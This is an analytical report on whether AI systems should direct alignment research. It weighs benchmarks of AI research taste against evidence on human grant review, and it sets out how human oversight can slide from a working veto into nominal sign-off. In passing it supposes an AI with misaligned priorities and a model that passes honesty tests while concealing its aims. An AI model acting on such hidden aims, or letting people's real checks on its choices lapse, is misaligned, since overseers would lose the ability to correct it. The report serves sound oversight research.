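# Is Anything Lost if AI Directs Alignment Research Better Than Humans Do?

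## The question and the argument that nothing is lost

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to check that they do. Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how much it knows or how decent its aims are. In an example from Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an AI that runs a phishing campaign just as a scammer wishes is aligned with the scammer. Some alignment researchers work on interpretability, which studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining its insides. Others build tests, for instance of whether a model reports honestly what it has done. Few people do this work. Transformer puts the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk at about 100 when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and at roughly six times that by 2025.

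AI systems now do much of the work in alignment research. If they also come to choose what to research, and choose better than people would, it is not obvious that anyone would have grounds to object.

### Doing research and directing it

A project from April 2026 shows the difference between directing research and doing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how agents built on Claude, the company's AI model, worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents did the research, designing every experiment themselves. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about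 a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it is narrower than the 97% suggests.

In that project, the people kept the job of setting research direction, which means choosing which questions to pursue, deciding what counts as progress on them, and dividing staff and computing power. A researcher sets direction by picking a problem for the month, and a company does so by splitting its processors between making models more capable and making them safe. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week of July 2026 went to safety work, a split that somebody chose or let happen. That share understates the effort, because safety research usually needs less computing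 power than frontier training does.

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. A person or a machine can have this skill without having the role of directing research, and vice versa.

The line is blurrier in practice than in the definitions. Research consists largely of small decisions about what to try next, and an agent that designs its own experiments already makes them. The higher-level choices at issue here are which projects to start, what they must show, and when to stop them.

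The usual argument for handing those choices to AI is that time may be short. The Anthropic researcher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that making far more capable AI safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, perhaps done very quickly, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI labour speeds up the building of more capable systems while safety work still depends on people, they may not finish that work in time. He therefore wants AI that can safely perform all the cognitive tasks of alignment research, including deciding what to work on, at or above the level of top human experts. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has a similar goal. Transformer quotes him describing a model that is as good at alignment research as its makers and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well.

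### Four ways to divide the choice

Suppose a team uses nearly all its computing power for interpretability. An AI system that has read all the team's work proposes moving half of that power to honesty tests. The proposal may well be right. What the team gives up by following it depends on what checks, if any, the proposal must pass before it takes effect.

The AI might only give advice. It writes a memo, the team's lead reads it alongside other opinions, and the team acts on it only if she decides it should.

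The AI may choose subject to a working veto. The new split takes effect on Monday unless the lead objects. She can see the reasons for it, knows enough to tell a weak case from a strong one, has time to look, and can restore the old split. Carlsmith imagines something close to this, a fully automated research process that runs ahead while people evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they see a problem.

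A third arrangement, nominal sign-off, looks the same on paper. The AI chooses and the lead signs, but the case for its choice rests on several hundred experiments that no one on the team has read and on forecasts that the lead cannot check. She could refuse, but she never does because she has no basis for refusing.

Or the AI chooses alone. The scheduler reassigns the processors, and the team finds out from a usage chart, if anyone looks at it.

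Ceding direction means letting an AI system's choice of research direction stand without a human judgement that could in practice overturn it. This includes sole choice by the AI and nominal sign-off by a human, but not advice or a working veto, as long as people can still assess the AI's proposals and reject them. An organisation can slide from a working veto into nominal sign-off without changing its written procedures, for example when the number of proposals rises from one a month to forty a day and reviewers can no longer read them carefully. Advice also becomes ceding once the lead follows every memo because she can no longer assess any of them. A team unsure whether it has ceded direction could put a deliberately bad proposal in the queue and see whether anybody stops it.

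Mint reports that Anthropic's offline monitoring of its AI agents flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most pressing cases reach a person. That system looks for dangerous behaviour and doesn't assess research agendas, but people with a veto over a large volume of AI research decisions would also be able to review only a small share of them.

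Letting an AI direct research also differs from what Carlsmith calls "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that automated alignment research is safe or good. A laboratory could let an AI choose every research question and still have people check every answer, or it could have people choose the questions and leave the checking to AI.

### Who directs research in late 2026

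OpenAI and Anthropic both describe people as still in charge of research direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says that "People still set our research priorities". Staff also choose which ideas and findings deserve more work, and they still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The document also announces that OpenAI has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. But over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

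OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is limited evidence that the agents set little direction, because the measure counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and an agent could set a great deal of direction in very few of them. An instruction to reassign half a computing cluster takes one sentence, while the resulting code can run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's plain statement about priorities is stronger evidence, though it is the company's account of itself.

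By Anthropic's measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but this figure doesn't show who chose the tasks. The term comes from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which catalogues more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rates from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each. "Leads" is level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a person's high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Only at level 5, according to Mint's account of the definition, would the AI identify the problem and determine what work it calls for. Anthropic reports none of the work it measured at that level.

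Another weakness of the measurement is that an AI system graded how much AI systems do. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic assembled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, that Claude then investigated how staff and AI had carried them out, and that a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

The only outside check is an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, and it comes second-hand. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a study of research judgement in AI agents, reports that METR examined agents inside four frontier laboratories and found no sign that any laboratory let them set its research agenda or budget. The assessment covers only February and March 2026, before most of the rise in Anthropic's figure.

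This may not last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*, which relays a Fortune article, describes a system that would generate its own research questions with less human supervision. Anthropic treats research taste as a human advantage "for now" and suggests that it may be another capability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire. Anthropic also sketches a future in which AI does most of the development work while people keep setting directions and judging results. But nothing in the technology guarantees that people would keep that role once AI was better at it.

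### The argument in five premises

Suppose humans are worse than AI at directing alignment research. The case for handing the job over without regret is as follows, where "we" means the people the research is supposed to serve.

1. The AI's research taste is better than ours.
2. It is better by priorities that we endorse.
3. We have good grounds to believe this.
4. If the AI chose badly, people could find the mistake and undo it, or else the mistake would cost less than keeping control.
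5. Nothing of value lies in humans choosing as such.

Therefore, ceding direction to the AI loses nothing.

The argument is respectable. People often hand choices to better judges, and a team that insisted on its own worse plan out of pride would let down everyone who depends on its results. But the first premise supports the conclusion much less than it appears to.

The AI predicts that the proposed move of half the computing power to honesty tests will yield three solid findings within a year, and that the interpretability work displaced would have yielded one. Even if this prediction is right, and the AI is nearly always right about such things, whether the move is a good one depends on what each finding is worth. The lost interpretability result might be worth more than the other three together if it would have exposed a model that passes honesty tests while concealing its aims. Priorities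 are the weights that a chooser gives to different research results, and they are separate from forecasts of which projects will succeed. An AI has misaligned priorities when its weights differ from those that the people it serves would endorse, even if it is hiding nothing. The second premise rules out misaligned priorities.

We could define "better" to include the right priorities, so that an AI has better taste only if it chooses better by our standards. The second premise then follows from the first, but the third becomes harder to meet, since we need grounds for believing both that the AI forecasts well and that it weighs results as we would.

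Those grounds matter because the team has to decide before it sees the results. If the AI is better on both counts but nobody has good reason to think so, the lead who cedes to it is right only by luck. The field does not yet offer much basis for that judgment. When Transformer asked alignment researchers how they would establish that an AI system was ready to take on alignment research, they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do it independently, and no consensus on what would be good enough.

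Even a chooser with excellent taste and the right priorities will sometimes be wrong, and the fourth premise concerns what happens then. If the honesty tests turn out to measure nothing useful and the team notices in March, it has lost a few months. If the team no longer has anyone who could notice, the same error can affect all the later work built on it. A team that has handed over individual choices may still be able to end the arrangement, and the fourth premise depends heavily on whether it really can.

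The last premise concerns whether human direction has value apart from the research results. It might have only instrumental value, meaning value for what it brings about, and then a better director would make it redundant. But if it also has final value, meaning value for its own sake, something is lost when people stop directing the research, however good the results are.

Granting that the AI has better taste therefore leaves four premises to defend. If one of them fails, how much follows depends on what "loss" means. A loss in one respect means giving up something of value, while a loss on balance means ending up worse off after counting the gains. A team that lets an AI direct its research and finds a dangerous flaw in a model six months sooner may lose practice in choosing what to study but still come out well ahead.

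Read strictly, the argument concludes that nothing is lost in any respect, and the fourth premise does not quite support that. According to its first half, humans keep the power of correction. According to its second half, they may lose that power, but the loss is worth accepting on balance. Someone who relies on the second half should conclude that ceding is worth it, not that nothing is lost.

The consequences of being wrong also differ among the remaining premises. If only the fifth is false, something is lost by ceding, but the loss might be small compared with a large gain in safety. If the third is false, ceding might still turn out well, but no one would be justified in saying that it will. The second is the most dangerous to be wrong about, because the better the AI's taste in projects that will succeed, the more efficiently it would use the team's computing power on results that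 the people it serves did not most need.

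## What research taste is and how good AI systems' taste is

The first premise is that the AI's research taste is better than ours. We can't test this directly because there is no agreed list of projects that were worth doing. Researchers have tried at least four substitutes: what experienced researchers prefer, which idea performs better when tried, what a field goes on to publish or cite, and how valuable an experiment looks once someone has run it. An AI can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

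Suppose a team has a free month and can either rerun last year's honesty tests on this year's model or build a new kind of lie detector. Nearly everyone would choose the lie detector, but an AI prefers the rerun. Suppose also that the AI is right, because the old tests no longer work and three other teams rely on them. The AI has better taste than the people grading it, but whether it gets any credit depends on which choice they count as correct.

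### Agreement with experienced researchers

The test closest to alignment research comes from Anthropic. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models can tell which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Claude had derived most of the questions from real project pitches. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

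When the researchers worked alone, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, about what chance would give. After the discussions, and counting only judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and capped how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the label on 77% of these. The estimate is indirect because often no other single researcher had scored both proposals, so they had to combine scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

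Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, did best of the nineteen models, at 60%. The rest scored between 41% and 59%, all within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5's score is only just outside that range, and one of nineteen models could plausibly get that far by luck. But Fable 5 shows some sign of real skill, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more computation on reasoning, and it rose by the same amount when the model had to score proposals one at a time.

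So the researchers did better than the models, but how much better is uncertain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and on the 52 pairs without them, human agreement is about 70% and Fable 5 gets 62% right. Some of the models' errors look fixable. When both proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, although their instructions told them not to. When shown the question, Fable 5 got 31% of those 18 pairs right, compared with 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

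The main prompt tested mimicry as well as taste, because it told the model to predict one particular researcher's preference, "not your own". Baig and colleagues ran a second version that asked for the model's own judgement. Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%, and Fable 5 didn't change. No model passed 62% in either version, so poor mimicry doesn't explain the whole gap.

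Baig and colleagues also had five models compare the proposals separately on importance, tractability and novelty, which helps clarify the disagreement. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but hardly at all with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated fairly well with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but little with their own. The models seem to have detected the novelty that the researchers were rewarding but given it less weight. In this report's terms, that is partly a difference in priorities, but the test counts it as poor taste.

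The researchers differed among themselves in the same way. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 23%, the two researchers had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal.

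An AI that prefers the honesty rerun would lose the point here if the researcher who set the label liked new ideas. It could lose the point even if most researchers agreed with it, because on 16 of the 92 pairs the other researchers' scores mostly went against the label. A high score would show that an AI can stand in for an experienced researcher, which would be useful. But the score measures agreement with the researchers' labels, so an AI with better judgement than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them, just as an AI with worse judgement would.

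Baig and colleagues also report a small trial from December 2025, in which they entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship programme, against proposals from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The selectors were not told that AI had written the two proposals, and nobody noticed. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The team had picked the two from forty AI-written candidates, so the results partly reflect human taste.

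### Predicting which idea will work

One part of taste is judging which of two ideas will work better, and trying both is a better test of that judgment than asking for opinions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The task was to predict which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. Student annotators checked the 1,585 pairs in the test set against the papers. At least one idea in each pair was newer than the training data of GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model they built on.

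Wen and colleagues report that off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing. GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored similarly. But each model saw every pair in both orders and got no credit if its two answers conflicted, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. A score near 50% may therefore reflect a little skill.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs and added a tool that finds and summarises related papers. Accuracy was much higher, at 77%.

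They then compared this system with 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. The test used 45 pairs from five topics, with five researchers assigned to each topic. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researcher on each topic, chosen after the scores were in, brought the human total to 27 (60%). The system therefore beat typical experts by seven pairs and the best ones by two, which is too small a difference to show much. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and someone about to commit half a year to one of the ideas would presumably think for longer.

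A system trained on published results might score well just by picking the newer idea, because papers tend to report that their new method beat the old ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, where researchers had spent about 103 hours implementing each idea. It got 21 right, while guessing would get 16 or 17. They acknowledge that they can't rule out other shortcuts.

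Unlike asking experts, this design can show that an AI forecasts better than people, because the experiment's results show who was right. But it doesn't test whether either idea was worth trying. A new way of breaking a model's safeguards can beat the alternative on all three benchmarks without teaching anyone anything about making models safe. The test also couldn't include the choice between the honesty rerun and the lie detector, since those two projects aren't measured by the same score.

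### Matching what a field goes on to do

Another option is to leave the verdict to the research community and wait. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact in citations. Let c₁(p) be the number of times other papers cite paper p in its first year, c₂(p) the number in its second, and so on. With E for expected value, the paper's impact is

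I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

A model's judgement is measured by the share of paper pairs, matched by field and date, in which it picks the paper with the larger I. In practice, Tong and colleagues have to use the citations papers have received so far.

The researchers assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding it for picking the more-cited paper in each pair from the titles and abstracts alone. Its accuracy on 1,000 test pairs rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, later than anything in the training set, its accuracy was 83.1%.

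OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking got 81.6% on the main test without any such training. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 48% when predicting what safety researchers prefer. The tasks differ in difficulty, because Tong and colleagues built their pairs from papers with clearly unequal citation counts. Still, someone judging whether OpenAI's models have taste would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

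Tong and colleagues also used the trained judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model suggests several follow-ups to a paper, the judge compares every idea with every other, and training rewards the ideas that win most often. They report that the resulting ideas have higher potential impact than those of the models they started from. The risk is that the second model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. In one example, the judge preferred a paper on an optimisation algorithm to one on synthetic training data partly because algorithms stay relevant for longer, and it also took account of "citation momentum". These are sensible considerations for predicting citations, but they have little bearing on which paper's results one should want.

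In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents propose research rather than how they judge it. They gave the agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then used two scores to compare the proposals with the papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

For citation matching, Zhong and colleagues measure the overlap between two reference lists as the number of works both cite divided by the number either cites. They find each document's closest match in the other set and average the overlaps, in both directions. For idea matching, AI models summarise each document under five headings (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan) and identify the headings under which two documents agree. Agreement counts for more if it is rare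 among human papers. For comparison, they also scored the 2026 papers against one another.

The agents reached about 26% of that human level on citations and 18% on ideas. They took up the field's problems far more often than its approaches. This is partly expected, since human papers also share problems more often than methods.

The study's design makes the agents look worse than a current AI system might. The six models were mostly small or old, and the only one from Anthropic was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. The agents' library also stopped in December 2025, while a person writing in August 2026 could read everything that had come out since January.

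A more basic doubt is whether matching the field's ideas is a sign of taste at all, and Zhong and colleagues' own data support that doubt. Eleven reviewers read 192 documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which was which. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model in the study, had matched the most human ideas, but the reviewers rated its proposals lowest, at 22.5 out of 100 overall against 49.5 for the human papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had matched very few human ideas, but its proposals scored 46.9 overall and beat the human papers on soundness and contribution. The ratings are rough, with only 16 proposals per model, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to noise.

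Zhong and colleagues conclude that the AI proposals without a human counterpart were weaker directions, not opportunities the field had missed. These proposals trailed the human papers by 26 points on expected success, while proposals with a counterpart trailed by 15. The conclusion is probably right for these models, but it would be less convincing for an AI with better taste than the reviewers, because expected success is a forecast, and the experts Wen and colleagues tested could not forecast much better than chance. The reviewers also often suspected AI authorship, labelling the work AI-generated in 86% of reviews of AI proposals and 39% of reviews of human papers.

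The honesty rerun does badly on all of these scores. Few people would cite it, and nobody in the field did anything like it.

### Worth after the experiment has been run

Kanke provides the most recent evidence, because the six models tested include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An agent received a recent NLP paper with its code and proposed five small experiments. For each, it defined in advance what result would count as a pass and estimated how likely a pass was. It then ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. A separate AI implemented all five, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors rated how sound and valuable the results were. Two more AI judges searched for earlier work.

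Of 415 experiments, 194 were rated sound, valuable and new. The agents can clearly produce worthwhile small experiments, but only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way the AI reviewers did not find obvious.

The agents were less good at telling which of their experiments to run. An agent's top-ranked experiment was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick from its five. But the ranking did only 3 percentage points better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). This suggests that ranking the ideas added little, though it doesn't quite show that the agents lack taste, because an agent that writes its best idea first has already used some. The top-ranked experiment was also sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick.

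The results for the forecasts were similar. Kanke used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), where lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while giving every experiment the average pass rate from the other papers scored 0.240, so the agents had some ability to predict results. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and the five experiment descriptions, did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. A good human researcher would hope that working on a problem improved their forecasts more than this.

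No human took part, so Kanke's results can't show whether people would have chosen better, and the first premise is a comparison with people. The auditing is also a problem, because all three auditors were AI models, and two of them were also contestants and ran the experiments. The ranking had no consequences, since every experiment was going to run, and an agent with a real budget to spend might think harder. Kanke suggests giving agents and human researchers the same budget to divide among their own ideas, which would be much closer to what a research director does.

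Seeing the result removes some of the guesswork. This would help the honesty rerun, because auditors can see in the data when a test has stopped working. They still have to judge how much a result matters, and they tended to favour obvious follow-ups and experiments that had passed. An experiment too close to earlier work also fails the "new" requirement, however useful its result. An AI with unusual but sound priorities would again depend on its graders sharing them.

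### Next steps in real research sessions

Anthropic has directly compared its models with its own researchers, on much smaller choices. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which staff worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the 129 comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

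Anthropic picked these moments because the human choice had room for improvement, as the company points out. To check the judge, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

Neither set is typical, but together they allow a rough calculation. Suppose every decision resembles one set or the other, and the AI wins 64% of those where researchers were heading into a detour and 20% of the rest. It would then win more than half of all decisions only if researchers were heading into a detour more than two-thirds of the time. Anthropic doesn't report how often they are, but a rate that high would be unusual. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the selection favoured both models equally.

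The judge is a weak point here too. It chose the human's answer in most of the strong cases, so it doesn't always favor a model's answer, but it may still be biased toward them. It had information only about where the researcher's path led, because nobody tried the AI's suggestion. "Better" therefore means that a Claude model rated the suggestion better after seeing how the researcher's choice turned out. Deciding what to check next in a failing training run is also very different from deciding what a team should study this year.

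### How far the first premise holds today

The first premise is unproven as a claim about AI systems in general choosing alignment projects, and it is probably false of the models tested on TASTE. People did better than those models on that test, the only one of these made up entirely of safety proposals. AI systems have done better than people at a narrower skill, forecasting which of two methods will score higher, though that was after special training and on a few dozen pairs. The agents also outdid two Anthropic researchers on an AI safety problem, but people had chosen the problem, so that result doesn't show that AI is better at choosing projects.

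None of this justifies much confidence that people will stay ahead. TASTE only covers models up to July 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. More capable models have not yet scored better on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 56%, and Claude Opus 5, released nine months later and far more capable, got 51%. But a model that shows no taste may just lack the right training. GPT-4.1 also seemed very bad at forecasting results until Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 past cases, after which it gained 25 percentage points.

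The difficulty is finding practice material. Conference papers supply thousands of pairs in which one method beat another, and citation databases supply hundreds of thousands in which one paper got more attention, but there is no comparable stock of alignment projects whose worth is now known. Baig and colleagues needed ten researchers and several rounds of filtering to get 92 pairs, and those pairs record preferences rather than known worth. So AI is likely to pull ahead soonest in forecasting results and anticipating what a field will notice. Its ability to judge how much a result would matter for safety could lag well behind, and an AI that was excellent at the first two could easily be mistaken for one that had all three skills.

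An AI could have quite ordinary taste and still judge research better than humans do, because human taste may not be very good. Researchers working alone agreed with each other about safety proposals 53% of the time, and panels of five experts got 22 of 45 method comparisons right.

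## How well humans direct research

Nobody has measured how well people direct alignment research as a whole. The best evidence comes from biomedicine, where public funders have kept decades of records on how reviewers scored proposals and what the funded projects produced.

### Novel proposals and leading scientists

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 medical researchers scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, on a ten-point scale without seeing the applicants' names. This produced 2,130 scores.

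Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty by pairing its standard subject keywords in every possible way and calculating the share of pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. With other features of the proposals held constant, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, a difference of about one standard deviation. This difference came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

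The size of the penalty is less certain than it looks. Novelty can't be assigned at random, so Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for topic, the applicant's publication record, the number of references and many other factors. They had the data to do this for only 689 scores, or about fifty proposals. Without the adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier working paper, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012), *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, reports a smaller penalty, a drop of 4.5 percentile points in the ranking for a proposal one standard deviation more novel.

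Marking down a novel proposal is also a mistake only if the proposal was better than the reviewers thought, and nobody ran all 150 projects to find out. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misread unfamiliar ideas, but accept that very novel work may turn out worse on average.

Their result on expertise is firmer, because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research, with a difference of about one point between the most distant proposals and the closest. Ranking proposals by the closest expert's score alone, instead of the average of all their reviewers' scores, moved a proposal by 32 places on average. Some of that movement is noise, since one person's score is less stable than an average of about fourteen, but it suggests that a project's chances depend a lot on who reviews it.

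Leading scientists can also steer a field without reviewing anything. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They compared these scientists' 3,076 narrow subfields with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died.

After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase was largest for the most cited papers. Among the top 1% by citations, output from people who had never worked with the star rose by about 38%. Most of the newcomers came from other subfields. They worked on the subfield's main questions but brought in newer ideas, and the growth came from papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier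 work.

Few of the stars were in a position to use funding or journals to keep these people out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. If they are right, a field can neglect good approaches for years without anyone deciding to.

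This doesn't show that fields would be better off without stars. The newcomers published no more in total than before, because they did less work in other fields, and Azoulay and colleagues call the effect on social welfare ambiguous. A dominant figure may also help a young field settle on shared methods.

### What grant scores predict

Grant reviewers have some ability to predict which projects will be cited more. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, by Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, re-examined an analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. The original analysis found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, even among applicants with similar records.

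Fang and colleagues kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%, because the NIH's usual cut-off is rarely more lenient. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in output. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half would have a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

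The two results are compatible. Reviewers seem to be better at telling strong applications from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones, and any correlation looks weaker over a narrower range of scores. Neither analysis includes rejected applications, so if reviewers contribute mainly by weeding out bad proposals, these figures leave out most of their contribution. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top fifth of applications and the funder could then choose among them by lottery.

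The 54% isn't comparable with the 83% that Tong and colleagues' model achieved, because the reviewers judged plans, nearly all of them good, rather than finished papers.

### How far this carries over to alignment

Alignment researchers may not share the bias against novelty. The safety researchers in TASTE tended to prefer the proposals that AI models rated as more novel. But the two measures of novelty differ, and the TASTE proposals may not have been strange enough to trigger the bias. Still, alignment researchers could just as easily be too fond of new ideas, in which case they would neglect projects like the honesty rerun.

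Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences, where most researchers work in small, fairly independent subfields. Alignment research is much smaller, and some of it needs computing power that a few companies control. A company's leaders can refuse to fund an approach, which is a more direct power than most of the deceased star scientists in the study had. But many machine learning researchers could move into alignment.

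The finding most likely to apply to alignment research is that good plans are hard to rank. This difficulty doesn't depend on anything particular to medicine, and it is consistent with the near-chance agreement among TASTE's researchers when they worked alone. Alignment researchers often get results in days instead of years, which should give them more chances to learn from their mistakes, but they lack a good measure of success.

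### Automated alignment researchers

The closest direct test of human and AI choices within alignment comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten known ways a model can go wrong, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, they chose a small open model to fix, three to five benchmarks to improve on, and another benchmark that they hid from the AI agents.

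Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of the literature and a shared leaderboard, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap closed between the untrained model and a perfect mark:

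closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed across a failure's benchmarks. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

On all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

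To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to devise a method. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored them. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

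Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had no chance to see how an idea performed and revise it. There were also about four human ideas per failure and roughly 150 AI methods, and the best of 150 noisy scores will look good partly through luck. An AI with much worse taste could also win by producing more ideas, as long as a benchmark can pick out the best method. If one human idea in ten is excellent but only one AI idea in a hundred, four human ideas have a 34% chance of including an excellent one, while 150 AI ideas have a 78% chance.

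A second experiment is more relevant to who should choose research ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. But all the agents had read the same literature, and those given a human idea could drop it after a fair try. So the experiment shows only that one more researcher's suggestion added little to what the agents could already find in print, not that they could do without human ideas.

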